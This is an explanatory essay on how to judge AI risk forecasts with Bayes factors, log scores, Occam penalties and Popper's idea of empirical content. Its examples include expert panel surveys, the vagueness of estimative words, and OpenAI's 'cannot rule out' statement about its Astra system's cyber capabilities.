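# Telling honest uncertainty from empty content in AI risk models

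## How an AI risk model makes predictions, and why a wide one is suspect

An AI risk model is a set of claims about how artificial intelligence will develop and what harm may follow, from which people can draw forecasts. Some models are book-length arguments, some are spreadsheets, and some are unwritten views that experts use when they answer surveys. In one such survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the forecast of harm depends on the forecast of development. The survey counts an event as a global catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Assuming that AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI under rapid progress, but roughly 30% under slow progress.

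Many risk models give some probability to almost every outcome. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and found that only about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, while the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. The forecasts may be this wide because the future of AI is hard to foresee and the experts are reporting that fact. The width may instead protect the model, since its holders can say they allowed for whatever happens. Telling these explanations apart takes a little probability theory.

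### A small example

The panel's questionnaire, for example, gives three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, "slow progress", "moderate progress" and "rapid progress". The experts forecast how the panel will choose among them when that date comes. Suppose the observation is which description the most panelists choose, and two risk models predict it with invented probabilities. The "fast" model gives slow progress 10%, moderate 20% and rapid 70%. The "even" model gives each of them one third.

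Each of those lists is a predictive distribution, which gives the probability a model assigns in advance to every possible result of an observation. These probabilities must sum to one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and a well-known proponent of the view that AI endangers humanity, compares probability to a lump of clay divided among the outcomes. A modeller who puts more clay on "rapid" has less for the other outcomes.

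A list of percentages can add up to 100 without being a predictive distribution. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the panel's question, which asks what *percent of panelists* will choose each description, and objects that the survey's report presents the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The objection is sound, because an expert who felt sure that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would write 25%, even if they thought "rapid" would almost certainly not be the most common choice. Scenarios written for planning need similar care. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes one called Take-Off, which combines fast AI progress, misaligned systems that pose severe risks, substantial growth and widespread job losses. Half of that description could turn out to match 2030, so a forecaster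 would have to say beforehand how to count such a result.

Suppose the outcome in 2030 is "rapid". A model's likelihood is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so the fast model has a likelihood of 0.70 and the even model 0.33. The ratio of the two, 2.1, is the Bayes factor. A reader updates her odds between the models by multiplying them by this factor. If she began by finding the even model twice as credible as the fast one, her prior odds were 1 to 2 for the fast model. They are now 1.05 to 1, so she finds the two about equally credible. If the outcome had been "slow" instead, the Bayes factor would have been 0.10 divided by 0.33, or 0.3, and her odds would have dropped to about 3 to 20.

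Bayes factors multiply over many results, and forecasters often use logarithms because sums are easier to handle than long products. A model's log score is the logarithm of its likelihood, added up over all the results so far, and higher is better. With logarithms to base 2, the "rapid" result gives the fast model a score of −0.51 and the even model −1.58. The difference, 1.07, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, 2.1. LessWrong's *Amount of Evidence* explains that this scale is measured in bits, or in decibels if one uses base 10, so one can state how much evidence a result supplies as well as which model it favors. If a model gives probability zero to something that then happens, its score becomes minus infinity, and later results cannot raise it.

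The same reasoning applies outside AI forecasting. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot that held rival hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran the experiments most likely to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. People who study AI risk mostly cannot choose their experiments as Adam could. Nobody can repeat the year 2030. The result in the example would also be evidence only about how AI develops, so the forecast of harm would remain almost untested.

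Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the world, or epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. Suppose an AI agent wrecks the files it is working on in one run out of twenty. An engineer who knows that rate exactly still cannot tell whether the next run will be a bad one, so her uncertainty is aleatoric. A colleague who does not know whether the rate is one in twenty or one in five also has epistemic uncertainty, which more test runs would reduce.

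The border between chance and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, argued that a throw of dice counts as chance only because the players don't know the initial conditions. The rules of the game, such as shaking the dice in a box, exist to keep players from measuring those conditions, and a physicist with good instruments might be able to predict a throw that others could not. A bare "50%" in a forecast doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. This matters for a risk model because, if the uncertainty is epistemic, someone else may already know better.

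### The suspicion

Popper gave the classic reason for distrusting a model that allows for everything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Karl Popper*, he held that scientific theories entail predictions that later observation might show to be false. He measured how much a theory tells us by how many possible events it rules out, and called this its empirical content. The more a theory rules out, the more ways observation could refute it. "All planets move in circles" has more content than "all planets move in ellipses", because every circle is an ellipse, so the first claim rules out everything the second does, plus non-circular ellipses. In the AI example, "rapid" rules out two results, "moderate or rapid" rules out one, and "slow, moderate or rapid" rules out none.

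Popper said that the more a claim forbids, the less probable it is by its logical form alone. He thought science aims for claims that forbid a lot, even though someone who wants above all to be right should forbid very little. His model example in *Science* (1957), the text of a lecture, was Einstein's theory of gravitation. The theory implied that starlight would bend as it passed near the sun, so stars near the sun would appear to have moved slightly away from it. Eddington's eclipse expedition found this shift in 1919. If the shift had been absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail.

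Yudkowsky gave the second classic statement of this suspicion, drawing on a mistake of his own. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* he recalls someone in an online chatroom asking for advice about a friend with chest pains. Paramedics had supposedly told the friend it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky believed that ambulance crews always take such patients to hospital, if only for fear of lawsuits, so the story ought to have struck him as odd. Instead he reasoned that if the paramedics had left, it must really have been nothing. The friend had made the story up. Yudkowsky concluded that a model is useful for what it *cannot* explain, because "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge."

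That sentence could describe someone who gives every outcome the same probability beforehand, or someone who can produce a story for any outcome afterwards. It is plainly true of the second person but only partly true of the first. A gambler who gives each face of a fair die a probability of one sixth doesn't know which face will come up, but he knows something about the die that lets him win money from anyone who believes a six is due.

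### The defence of an honest 50%

However, a forecaster who says 50% has made no mistake if nobody can do better on that question. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a person's best estimate as the one that minimises the error she should expect, given her information and analysis. The Brier score measures error as the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster's evidence is evenly balanced, saying 50% gives an error of 0.25 whatever happens. Saying 90% gives an error of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, an average of 0.41. 50% also does better on the log score, with −1 bit against an average of about −1.74 for 90%, so a forecaster who sharpened her numbers to look scientific should expect to score worse.

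Popper's demand for bold theories and this defence of doubt conflict less than they seem to, because Popper was describing what a science should look for, while a forecaster has to report what her current information supports. But the defence works only if nobody can do better, and a definition relative to one person's information cannot establish that. Her 50% may be faultless given what she has read, while a colleague who has read more can honestly say 85%. So anyone who holds the even model still has to argue that nobody has the missing knowledge.

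### Wide, vacuous and evasive models

People use the word "vague" for three kinds of model that behave quite differently once a result comes in. A wide model has a fixed predictive distribution that spreads probability over many results. The even model is one. A vacuous model lets the probability of every uncertain result lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so that no result counts against it. "AI may advance quickly or slowly, and there is danger either way" is vacuous about the speed of progress. An evasive model is one whose predictions its holders choose or change once they know the result. In the example of 2030 the three look like this:

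| Model | Probability for "slow" | Probability for "moderate" | Probability for "rapid" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Vacuous | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | not fixed beyond the rule that it must be 1 |
| Evasive | 1, if "slow" wins | 1, if "moderate" wins | 1, if "rapid" wins | 3 |

The vacuous model has no definite likelihood. Its Bayes factor against the even model could be anything from 0 to 3, so the result moves the odds in no particular direction. Popper's example was the psychology of Freud and of Adler. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, another gives his life trying to save the child, and Popper found that either theory explained both men with equal ease. In Adler's theory, both men suffered from feelings of inferiority. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second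 that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper thought that such theories might contain important truths and might one day become testable, as some ancient myths had, but that the everyday observations that seemed to confirm them did not support them. Similarly, the danger that a vacuous AI risk model describes may be real, but the news cannot confirm the model.

The problem with the evasive model is that its probabilities add up to three, because its holders claim full credit for whichever of the three results occurs. According to Popper, Marx's followers did something similar. Marx's early predictions about the coming social revolution were testable and failed, and his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. Scientists revise refuted theories all the time, but it is wrong to revise a theory and still claim that the old version was right. Yudkowsky's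 chatroom story is another example. His belief about ambulance crews was specific enough to count against the story, and correctly did so, until he changed the belief to fit.

The even model is wide, and in one respect it looks as empty as the vacuous one, because it rules out none of the three results. Popper met the same difficulty with probability in general. If a coin comes up heads every time, everyone will in practice stop believing it is fair, but no run of heads, however long, strictly contradicts that belief. Popper admitted that this seemed fatal to his own ideas. He responded with a rule that scientists should treat extremely improbable results as forbidden, and should never attribute a regularity they can reproduce at will to a series of accidents. Without some such rule, he pointed out, one could "explain" even the law of gravity as a chance period of order in a random world,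 provided the world lasts long enough.

Under that rule, a uniform distribution has content because it implies how often each answer should occur. Suppose the two models are applied to thirty independent questions, each with a low, a middle and a high answer, and each model gives every question the same probabilities as before. The even model implies about ten answers of each kind. If the answers turn out to be 3 low, 6 middle and 21 high, they favor the fast model by nearly 13 bits, a Bayes factor of more than 7,000. If there are ten of each, they favor the even model by 14 bits, or more than 16,000 to 1. Evidence can therefore count against the even model. It would become vacuous only if its holder dismissed the 21 high answers as a fluke and kept doing so as the record grew.

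Judging an AI risk model therefore has to start with what it commits to, since nothing can be calculated without definite probabilities. The next step is to work out the Occam penalty, the likelihood a model loses by also giving probability to results that did not occur. Then the model is checked for calibration, meaning whether the things it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and for whether anyone predicts AI behaviour better. Three kinds of case need separate treatment after that: near-term results on which rival models agree, models that forecast the outcome but not the path, and models whose holders refuse to give a single probability. Critics call the theory of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, unfalsifiable because it forecasts the outcome but not the path. The search for evasion comes last, because it requires a record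 of what the model's holders claimed before and after the result.

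## Establishing what the model commits to

People usually state AI risk models in sentences, which don't assign probabilities to possible observations. For example, two people could read the same year of news and disagree about whether "AI agents will soon be breaking into companies' computers" had come true, even though the claim sounds definite.

To prevent that, whoever holds the model has to name an observable event, a date and a judge. The event needs a definition because "breaking in" might cover agents that a criminal directs, or only agents that act against their instructions. A specific date has to replace "soon." Someone, preferably with no stake in the answer, has to rule on the doubtful cases. This version would do: "By 31 December 2027, at least ten companies will have reported publicly that an AI agent entered their systems against its operator's instructions, in the judgement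 of three security researchers whom both sides accept."

The next question for the holder is which results would surprise her. People can often answer this before they can give a probability. If both zero break-ins and five hundred would surprise her, the model has some content. If no result would, she may be spreading her probability evenly or making no prediction at all. Finding out which requires asking her for probabilities, or at least for bounds such as "60% or more".

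The holder should also say what her model implies if other events occur, and how likely those events are. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) described how his fellow CIA analysts handled questions they could not answer. They wrote that something would probably continue if certain conditions held, then discussed those conditions without estimating how likely any of them was. Suppose the holder gives her forecast of ten break-ins a 90% chance if companies let agents use the internet freely, and a 40% chance if they don't. Her overall forecast could then be anywhere between 40% and 90%. If she adds that free access has a 70% chance, her overall forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 10% for an AI-related catastrophe was also conditional, so nobody will be able to score it if progress turns out to be slow.

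### One model, four observables

A risk model can give a wide range of predictions for one observable and a narrow range for another, so it makes little sense to call the whole model wide or vacuous. In an invented example, a forecaster's model is that AI agents will break into outside systems more often as they get better at hacking, and that their developers will tighten controls only after an incident becomes public. She answers four questions about 2027, also with invented figures. The last column gives the log score she would lose if the result she least expected occurred.

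| Observable | What the model gives | Least expected result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any large developer report that its agent broke into another organisation's systems? | 95% yes, 5% no | No report | 4.3 bits |
| After the first such report, does that developer pause some of its training within 30 days? | 80% yes, 20% no; no forecast if there is no report | No pause | 2.3 bits |
| Which of three named developers reports first, if one of them does? | 1/3 each | None stands out | 1.6 bits in every case |
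| What is the US unemployment rate in December? | Anything from 0 to 1 for every rate | None | Undefined |

The model makes a specific prediction in the first row and none in the last. Critics can't fairly fault it for the missing prediction, since nobody should expect a theory of computer security to forecast the labour market. But someone who holds the model can't cite a rise in unemployment as support for it either. If they had argued in public that AI break-ins would wreck the economy, the lack of a prediction about unemployment would be a real gap.

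Width also depends on how people group the results. The model in the third row has no favorite, but it gives a two-thirds probability that the first developer on the list will not be the first to report. Adding up many results can have a larger effect. When the even model from the earlier example is applied to thirty independent questions, its forecast for each question is as wide as possible, but it gives a probability of about 97% that between 5 and 15 of the thirty answers will be low. Anyone who says that a model "predicts nothing" should therefore specify which observable they mean.

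### What the usual words commit an author to

Most published claims about AI risk use a word where the procedure requires a number. Such a word can hide wide disagreement, as Kent discovered in March 1951, after an official US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording but not on a forecast, so a year without an attack would have counted far more against some of their estimates than others.

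Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the words for probability. They dropped their first chart, which had eleven grades, because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) through "probable" (75%, give or take about 12) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). The agencies never adopted it as a standard.

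Later research found that people agree fairly well on what "likely" means. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on common phrases. The analysts most often chose 70% for "likely", and 83% of them answered within ten points of that. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reported on an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. Thimons (2026) summarised the quiz data in *Tidy Tuesday*. The median for "likely" was 75%, and the middle four fifths of answers lay between 60% and 85%. An author who calls a development likely has thus committed herself to a probability well above an even chance. If only three in ten of the things she calls likely happen, readers can fairly say that she was wrong.

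"Unlikely" is harder to use for risks. Kent pointed out that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a writer who calls it "improbable" will make it sound much less likely than she intends. The same is true of a writer who calls a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe "unlikely".

Saying that something "could" or "might" happen commits a writer to very little, since strictly only a demonstration that the event is impossible would contradict the claim. Wark's analysts most often read "could" as 50%, but only 60% of them came within ten points of that figure, too few for him to count as a consensus. Kucharski's participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability. Kent noticed that "the Soviets could develop this radar" may also mean only that they have the ability. "AI could design a pathogen" has the same double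 meaning, and evidence about the capability doesn't settle how probable the event is. When "could" is used with a quantity, it may refer to the top of the range. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon describe experiments in which people who saw a bell-shaped spread of outcomes tended to link possibility with the largest ones, which were also improbable. So "AI could eliminate 500 jobs at this firm" may give the far end of a forecast whose middle is 100.

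Adding an adjective to "possibility" makes its meaning even less clear. Wark's respondents put "serious possibility" anywhere from about 25% to 95%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 people about "real possibility", most answers fell between about 20% and 80%, the same range Kent had found among a handful of colleagues. "Realistic possibility" produced the most varied answers of any phrase in Kucharski's quiz. Its official UK meaning is a 40–50% chance, but the median reader put it at 60%, and a tenth of readers put it at 25% or lower. When an official uses the phrase correctly, the forecast is fairly precise, but most of the public will misread it.

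Radiologists have a similar problem, and researchers have measured how much of the vagueness in their reports came from wording. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* describes how researchers re-read the text of scan reports against fixed levels of certainty, without looking at the scans again. The share of reports that gave no clear answer fell from 15.5% to 12.0%, so some of the radiologists had known more than they wrote. The researchers could not get an answer from the wording alone in the remaining 12%, and many of those cases may have been honestly uncertain.

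Unlike the other phrases, "cannot rule out" describes the author's evidence, and its strength depends on what she would accept as ruling something out. Two people who both think an event has a 3% chance may disagree about whether they can rule it out. In veterinary medicine, *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* compared vets' reports on lymph node samples with the final diagnoses. In seven cases, the vets named a harmless condition as the main finding but wrote that they could not rule out lymphoma, and two of the seven turned out to be lymphoma. Of the 43 diagnoses they called "probable", 77% were correct. Seven cases are very few, but they suggest that people can use "cannot rule out" when the chance is well below one half.

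### OpenAI's statement about Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an AI system it had not yet released. The announcement followed several days of internal tests and expert assessment. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's safety rules. A system reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

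OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows an internal advisory group to conclude that a system has not crossed a threshold if its automated test results stay below levels that the company fixed beforehand. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule the level out implied that it had not reached that conclusion about Astra. An internal finding from the same week that Astra was safely below the threshold would have contradicted the statement, but a September finding that it was below would not have, because evidence can be inconclusive in August and conclusive a month later.

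The statement was nearly empty as a forecast of the September decision. Suppose we generously read "cannot rule out" as a probability of at least 5%, and a rival forecaster had said 50%. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the Bayes factor for the statement against the rival was between 0.1 and 2. If OpenAI had cleared Astra instead, it would have been between 0 and 1.9. Either result could have counted for or against the statement, depending on a probability that nobody had given. A forecast would have given that probability, as in "We put 80% on placing Astra at Critical by 30 September."

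That invented sentence also specifies what to check, namely whether OpenAI would place Astra at Critical. This matters because OpenAI was judging its own model. Its classification was easy to check, but whether Astra really met the definition depends partly on how many systems count as "many". The expert tests that OpenAI described had produced working attacks on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. OpenAI concluded from these and its other evidence that Astra qualified, though a stricter judge might have wanted more targets.

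OpenAI and others soon reworded the August statement. Tarre (2026) changed "cannot rule out" to "may" in the headline *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also used "may", and by September the company was recalling an assessment that Astra "might reach" the level. The analysts in Wark's survey most often read "may" as 50%, so a reader of the headline could reasonably have inferred an even chance, which OpenAI had never stated. "Might reach" can also refer to the future, whereas the original statement was about what Astra could already do.

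The wording was still reasonable for a precaution, though. Someone choosing a safeguard often needs to know only that the probability exceeds some low bar, whereas a forecaster is scored on her exact probability. Suppose delaying work on a system does 1 unit of harm, and developing a Critical system without safeguards does 50 on average. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the system is Critical exceeds 2%, so the decision is the same at 10% as at 90%. Tests are also better at showing that a capability exists than that it is absent, since users may later find ways to get more out of a system than the testers did. OpenAI's rules therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what a system can do. Under the same rules, work on safeguards begins once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

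OpenAI acted on the statement. It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, and it told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It later estimated that its expanded monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored systems. A company that accepts such sacrifices presumably thinks the danger is more than remote, so these actions give outsiders a rough lower bound on how likely OpenAI considers it, which the statement did not. The actions are still imperfect evidence, because OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident that summer, and a developer may have commercial reasons to advertise how capable its next product is.

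### The objection to numbers, and the use of bounds

Some people object that asking for numbers distorts the view it is supposed to record. A person may have a well-founded sense of how AI development tends to go, built up over years, without having any probabilities in mind. If someone presses her for a percentage, she may give one that depends on the wording of the question, and critics will then score that number instead of her view. Kent heard an early form of this objection from colleagues he called the "poets", one of whom accused him of lending language "a bogus precision".

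A stated 70% often means only "somewhere around 70%". In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the percentages were multiples of ten, and one participant in five rounded every answer. Pressure to give an estimate makes the imprecision worse. Kent described officials who told reluctant analysts that they would ask someone less expert if they got no estimate. The analysts once had to fill in tables about how a foreign power might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated the figures from the caveats.

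Someone who holds a risk model but distrusts exact percentages can often give a bound, which may be enough to show which way the evidence points. Suppose she says only that an event is more likely than not, while a rival gives it 10%. If the event happens, the Bayes factor is at least 5 in her favor. If it doesn't, the factor is at most 0.56, which counts against her.

Rankings can also be tested against outcomes. Suppose she declines to give percentages but will sort possible events by how likely they are, and we take twenty separate pairs from her list in which exactly one of the two events occurred. If her ranking is right and the events are independent, the higher-ranked event should have occurred in more than half of the pairs, on average. The chance that it occurred in five pairs or fewer would be at most about 2%, so that result would be strong evidence against her ranking. Rankings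 are noisy too, since some of Kucharski's participants reversed their choice when they saw the same two phrases again in the opposite order.

Sometimes someone who holds a risk model can give neither a bound nor a ranking. She may still be able to give a range of probabilities, which needs separate treatment, or she may only be able to say that the event is "possible". Kent wanted to reserve that word, without modifiers, for important events whose odds nobody can estimate. It gives planners a reason to prepare for the event, but it isn't a forecast, so a writer who uses it can't claim to have predicted the event if it occurs.

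## Working out the Occam penalty

Once a model has definite probabilities, a reader can calculate its Occam penalty, which is the likelihood it loses by spreading probability over many results. The probabilities must sum to one, so a model that spreads them evenly over n results gives each one 1/n, and its likelihood is 1/n whichever result occurs. A wider model has a larger n and therefore a smaller likelihood. Any rival that gave the actual result more than 1/n becomes more credible relative to it.

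In this invented example, two models predict in which quarter of 2027 an AI developer will first report that its agent broke into another organisation's systems. Both assume this will happen during the year. The wide model gives each quarter a probability of 0.25, while the sharp model gives the first quarter 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. A report in the first quarter would favour the sharp model by 0.7/0.25, or 2.8 to 1. A report in any other quarter would favour the wide model by 0.25/0.1, or 2.5 to 1.

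The sharp model also incurs a penalty. Compared with a forecaster who was certain of the right quarter, it loses half a bit if its favored quarter is correct and 3.3 bits if not, so it can do better or worse than the wide model, which always loses 2 bits. If the four quarters are equally likely, the result multiplies the sharp model's odds relative to the wide model by 2.8 a quarter of the time and by 0.4 the rest of the time, which averages exactly 1. Over a long series of such questions, the sharp model will outscore the wide one only if its favored quarter is correct more than about 47% of the time.

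The gain can be far larger when one prediction is much more precise than the other. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) retells an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to pick three days out of thirty. If the first theory treats them all as equally likely, and it rains on exactly the days the second theory named, the second theory gains on the first by a factor of 4,060.

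### Why the reason for the width makes no difference

The reason a model spreads its probability widely doesn't affect these calculations. *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, demonstrates this with three fair dice that have 6, 12 and 60 sides. Someone picks one of the dice at random, rolls it out of sight and announces a five. The probability of a five is 1/6 on the first die, 1/12 on the second and 1/60 on the third, so the six-sided die is ten times as likely to have been rolled as the sixty-sided one. The post credits the general rule to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. If one model spreads its probability evenly over a narrow range and another over a wide range, and the result falls inside both, the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two widths.

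The penalty is the same for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The sixty-sided die has a wide distribution purely because of chance. Now suppose a friend has written down a number from 1 to 60 and you know nothing about how she chose it. The number is already fixed, so no chance is left, but your probability for a five is again 1/60, and you would lose exactly as much to a rival who had narrowed the number down to six possibilities.

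The Occam penalty should apply to a model's uncertainty even when nobody could have avoided it, as an old method of catching plagiarists shows. Before computers, a publisher of mathematical tables could harmlessly round a number ending in 5 either up or down, so some publishers rounded these numbers at random to leave a hidden signature. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, imagine a table with about 100 such entries, and a later table by another publisher with the same pattern of rounding. The probability of this pattern is 1 if the second publisher copied the first, but one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30, if he worked independently. The hypothesis of independent work has to spread its probability over all the possible patterns, because nobody working independently could have foreseen the right one. But if that excused it from the penalty, a matching pattern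 could never count as evidence of copying.

A different objection is that the future of AI will happen only once, so there is no random process for the probabilities to describe. Physicists have had the same argument about theories that match observation only if some constant takes an extremely precise value. Many physicists distrust such theories and call them unnatural. James Wells objected that a value can be improbable only if a random process produced it. Because there is one universe and its constants are "just so", he thought it a fallacy to call any of them unlikely. Sabine Hossenfelder objected that a probability distribution over the values a constant might have had adds useless structure to a theory that needs only one value.

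Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, replies that both critics misunderstand the probabilities, which describe what a physicist does not know about the constant. She can be ignorant of it even if nothing random ever happened. His example is a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. It may be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi, which is fixed, or drawing on a source of random noise. Someone who has to predict the output without seeing the code is uncertain either way and needs a probability. If she knows only how often the program prints a 1 in the long run, and has no reason to treat one run differently from another, her probability of a 1 on the next run should equal that frequency. Chance therefore affects the calculation only through what she believes. Fowlie answers Hossenfelder that the distribution isn't part of the theory and so can't make it more complicated.

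Someone may spread her probability over every speed of AI progress because she thinks progress depends on accidents, or because she thinks it follows laws nobody has found yet. Either way, her likelihood is the probability she gave to the speed that occurs.

### Best fit and the Occam factor

Most risk models contain an adjustable quantity, such as a growth rate or the strength of a tendency. The likelihood of such a model is the average of the probabilities that its possible settings gave to what was observed, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each setting in advance. Suppose a model implies that break-ins by AI agents grow exponentially and assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four doubling times: 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The 12-month version gave a probability of 0.2 to the number of break-ins observed by the end of the year, and the other versions gave it almost none.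 The model's likelihood is then about 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. A rival model that allowed only the 12-month doubling time would have a likelihood of 0.2.

The model's likelihood is the best fit multiplied by the Occam factor. The best fit is the likelihood of the setting that best suits the result, here 0.2. The Occam factor is the fraction of this that remains after averaging, here 1/4. According to Fowlie, Stephen Gull introduced the split in 1988, and the Occam factor arises because Bayesian statistics averages over a model's settings instead of picking the best one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the physicist David MacKay recommends speaking of "log-likelihoods added to Occam factors".

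*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) gives a simple formula for a setting that can vary continuously. If only a narrow band of values fits the result well, the average probability of the result is roughly its peak probability, multiplied by the width of the band and by the probability density that the model had given to those values. If the model spread its probability evenly over a range, that density is one divided by the width of the range. The Occam factor is then the width of the band divided by the width of the range. For example, if a model allowed any doubling time from 1 to 41 months, and the data leave a band 4 months wide, the factor is 4/40, or a tenth.

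The simplest case comes from *Best-first Model Merging for Hidden Markov Model Induction* (Stolcke and Omohundro, 1994), a report on how computers can learn patterns in sequences such as speech. Two pundits forecast an election. One says that A, B and C each have a one-third chance of winning, and the other gives A and B a half each and everyone else no chance. B wins. The first pundit had three possible winners in mind, one of whom fits the result perfectly, so the best fit is 1 and the Occam factor is 1/3. The second pundit's best fit is also 1, but the Occam factor is 1/2. If both pundits were equally credible beforehand, the second is now ahead by 3 to 2. If C had won, the second pundit's likelihood would have been zero.

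Many adjustable settings can make the penalty enormous even when the fit is perfect. MacKay asks what comes next after −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people answer 15 and 19, because each number is 4 more than the last. A cubic formula with fractions such as −1/11 and 9/11 produces the same four numbers but continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. MacKay lets every whole number in both rules range from −50 to 50, except the denominators, which range from 1 to 50. The rule "add a fixed number" then gives the sequence a probability of about one in 10,000, and the cubic rule gives it about 2.5 in a trillion. If both rules are considered equally probable at the start, the data make the simpler one forty million times more probable than the cubic.

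In practice the wide model often fits a little better, so we have to check whether the better fit makes up for the penalty. Jefferys and Berger work through a case from astronomy. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and the pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arc-seconds of this shift per century. Some astronomers proposed an unseen planet, others a ring of matter around the sun or a small change to Newton's law of gravitation. Each proposal had a quantity that its supporters could adjust to fit the data. Einstein's general theory of relativity had no such quantity and predicted a shift of 42.9 arc-seconds.

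The measured value in the 1920s was 41.6, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Einstein's theory gave that value a probability density of 0.16. Jefferys and Berger treated the adjustable proposals as one "fudged Newtonian" theory that predicted a shift of around zero, give or take 50. This theory gave the measured value a density of only 0.0056, so the Bayes factor was 28.6 in Einstein's favor. If its adjustable quantity had been set after the measurement, the fudged theory would have matched the data exactly, with a density of 0.20. Its best fit was therefore better than Einstein's by a ratio of about 1.2, but its Occam factor of about 1/35 far outweighed this advantage.

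These figures depend on how widely the adjustable theory spreads its probability, which is partly a matter of judgement. Fowlie compares the usual law for a falling ball with a version that has an extra term. Four measurements favor the simpler law by about 120 to 1 if the prior allows the extra term to be large, but hardly at all if the prior keeps it close to zero. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, warn that Bayes factors remain sensitive to this choice even when the data are highly informative. The width does not always change which theory is favored, though. In Jefferys and Berger's comparison, Einstein's theory is favored by at least 27.76 to 1 whatever width they give its rival's bell curve. A reader should try several widths before relying on a Bayes factor.

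### How the penalty grows over many results

One result seldom settles anything, so it is useful to know how fast the evidence should build up. Let r stand for how often each result really occurs, and let a and b be the probabilities that two models give it. The expected log Bayes factor for the first model over the second, per observation, is the average of ln(a/b), with each result weighted by its true frequency:

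Σ r ln(a/b) = Σ r ln(r/b) − Σ r ln(r/a)

The two sides are equal because ln(a/b) equals ln(r/b) − ln(r/a). Each sum on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the log score a forecaster should expect to lose per observation by using a model's probabilities instead of the true frequencies. The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities match those frequencies and positive otherwise. In the long run, the model with the smaller divergence therefore gets the higher log score, and the gap between the two divergences determines how quickly its lead grows.

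The table gives the expected loss over 100 independent yes-or-no events for three forecasters, each of whom gives the same probability for every event. It uses natural logarithms, so the losses are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| True rate | Always says 0.5 | Always says 0.6 | Always says 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 51.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 31.1 |
| 0.9 | 36.8 | 22.6 | 0 |

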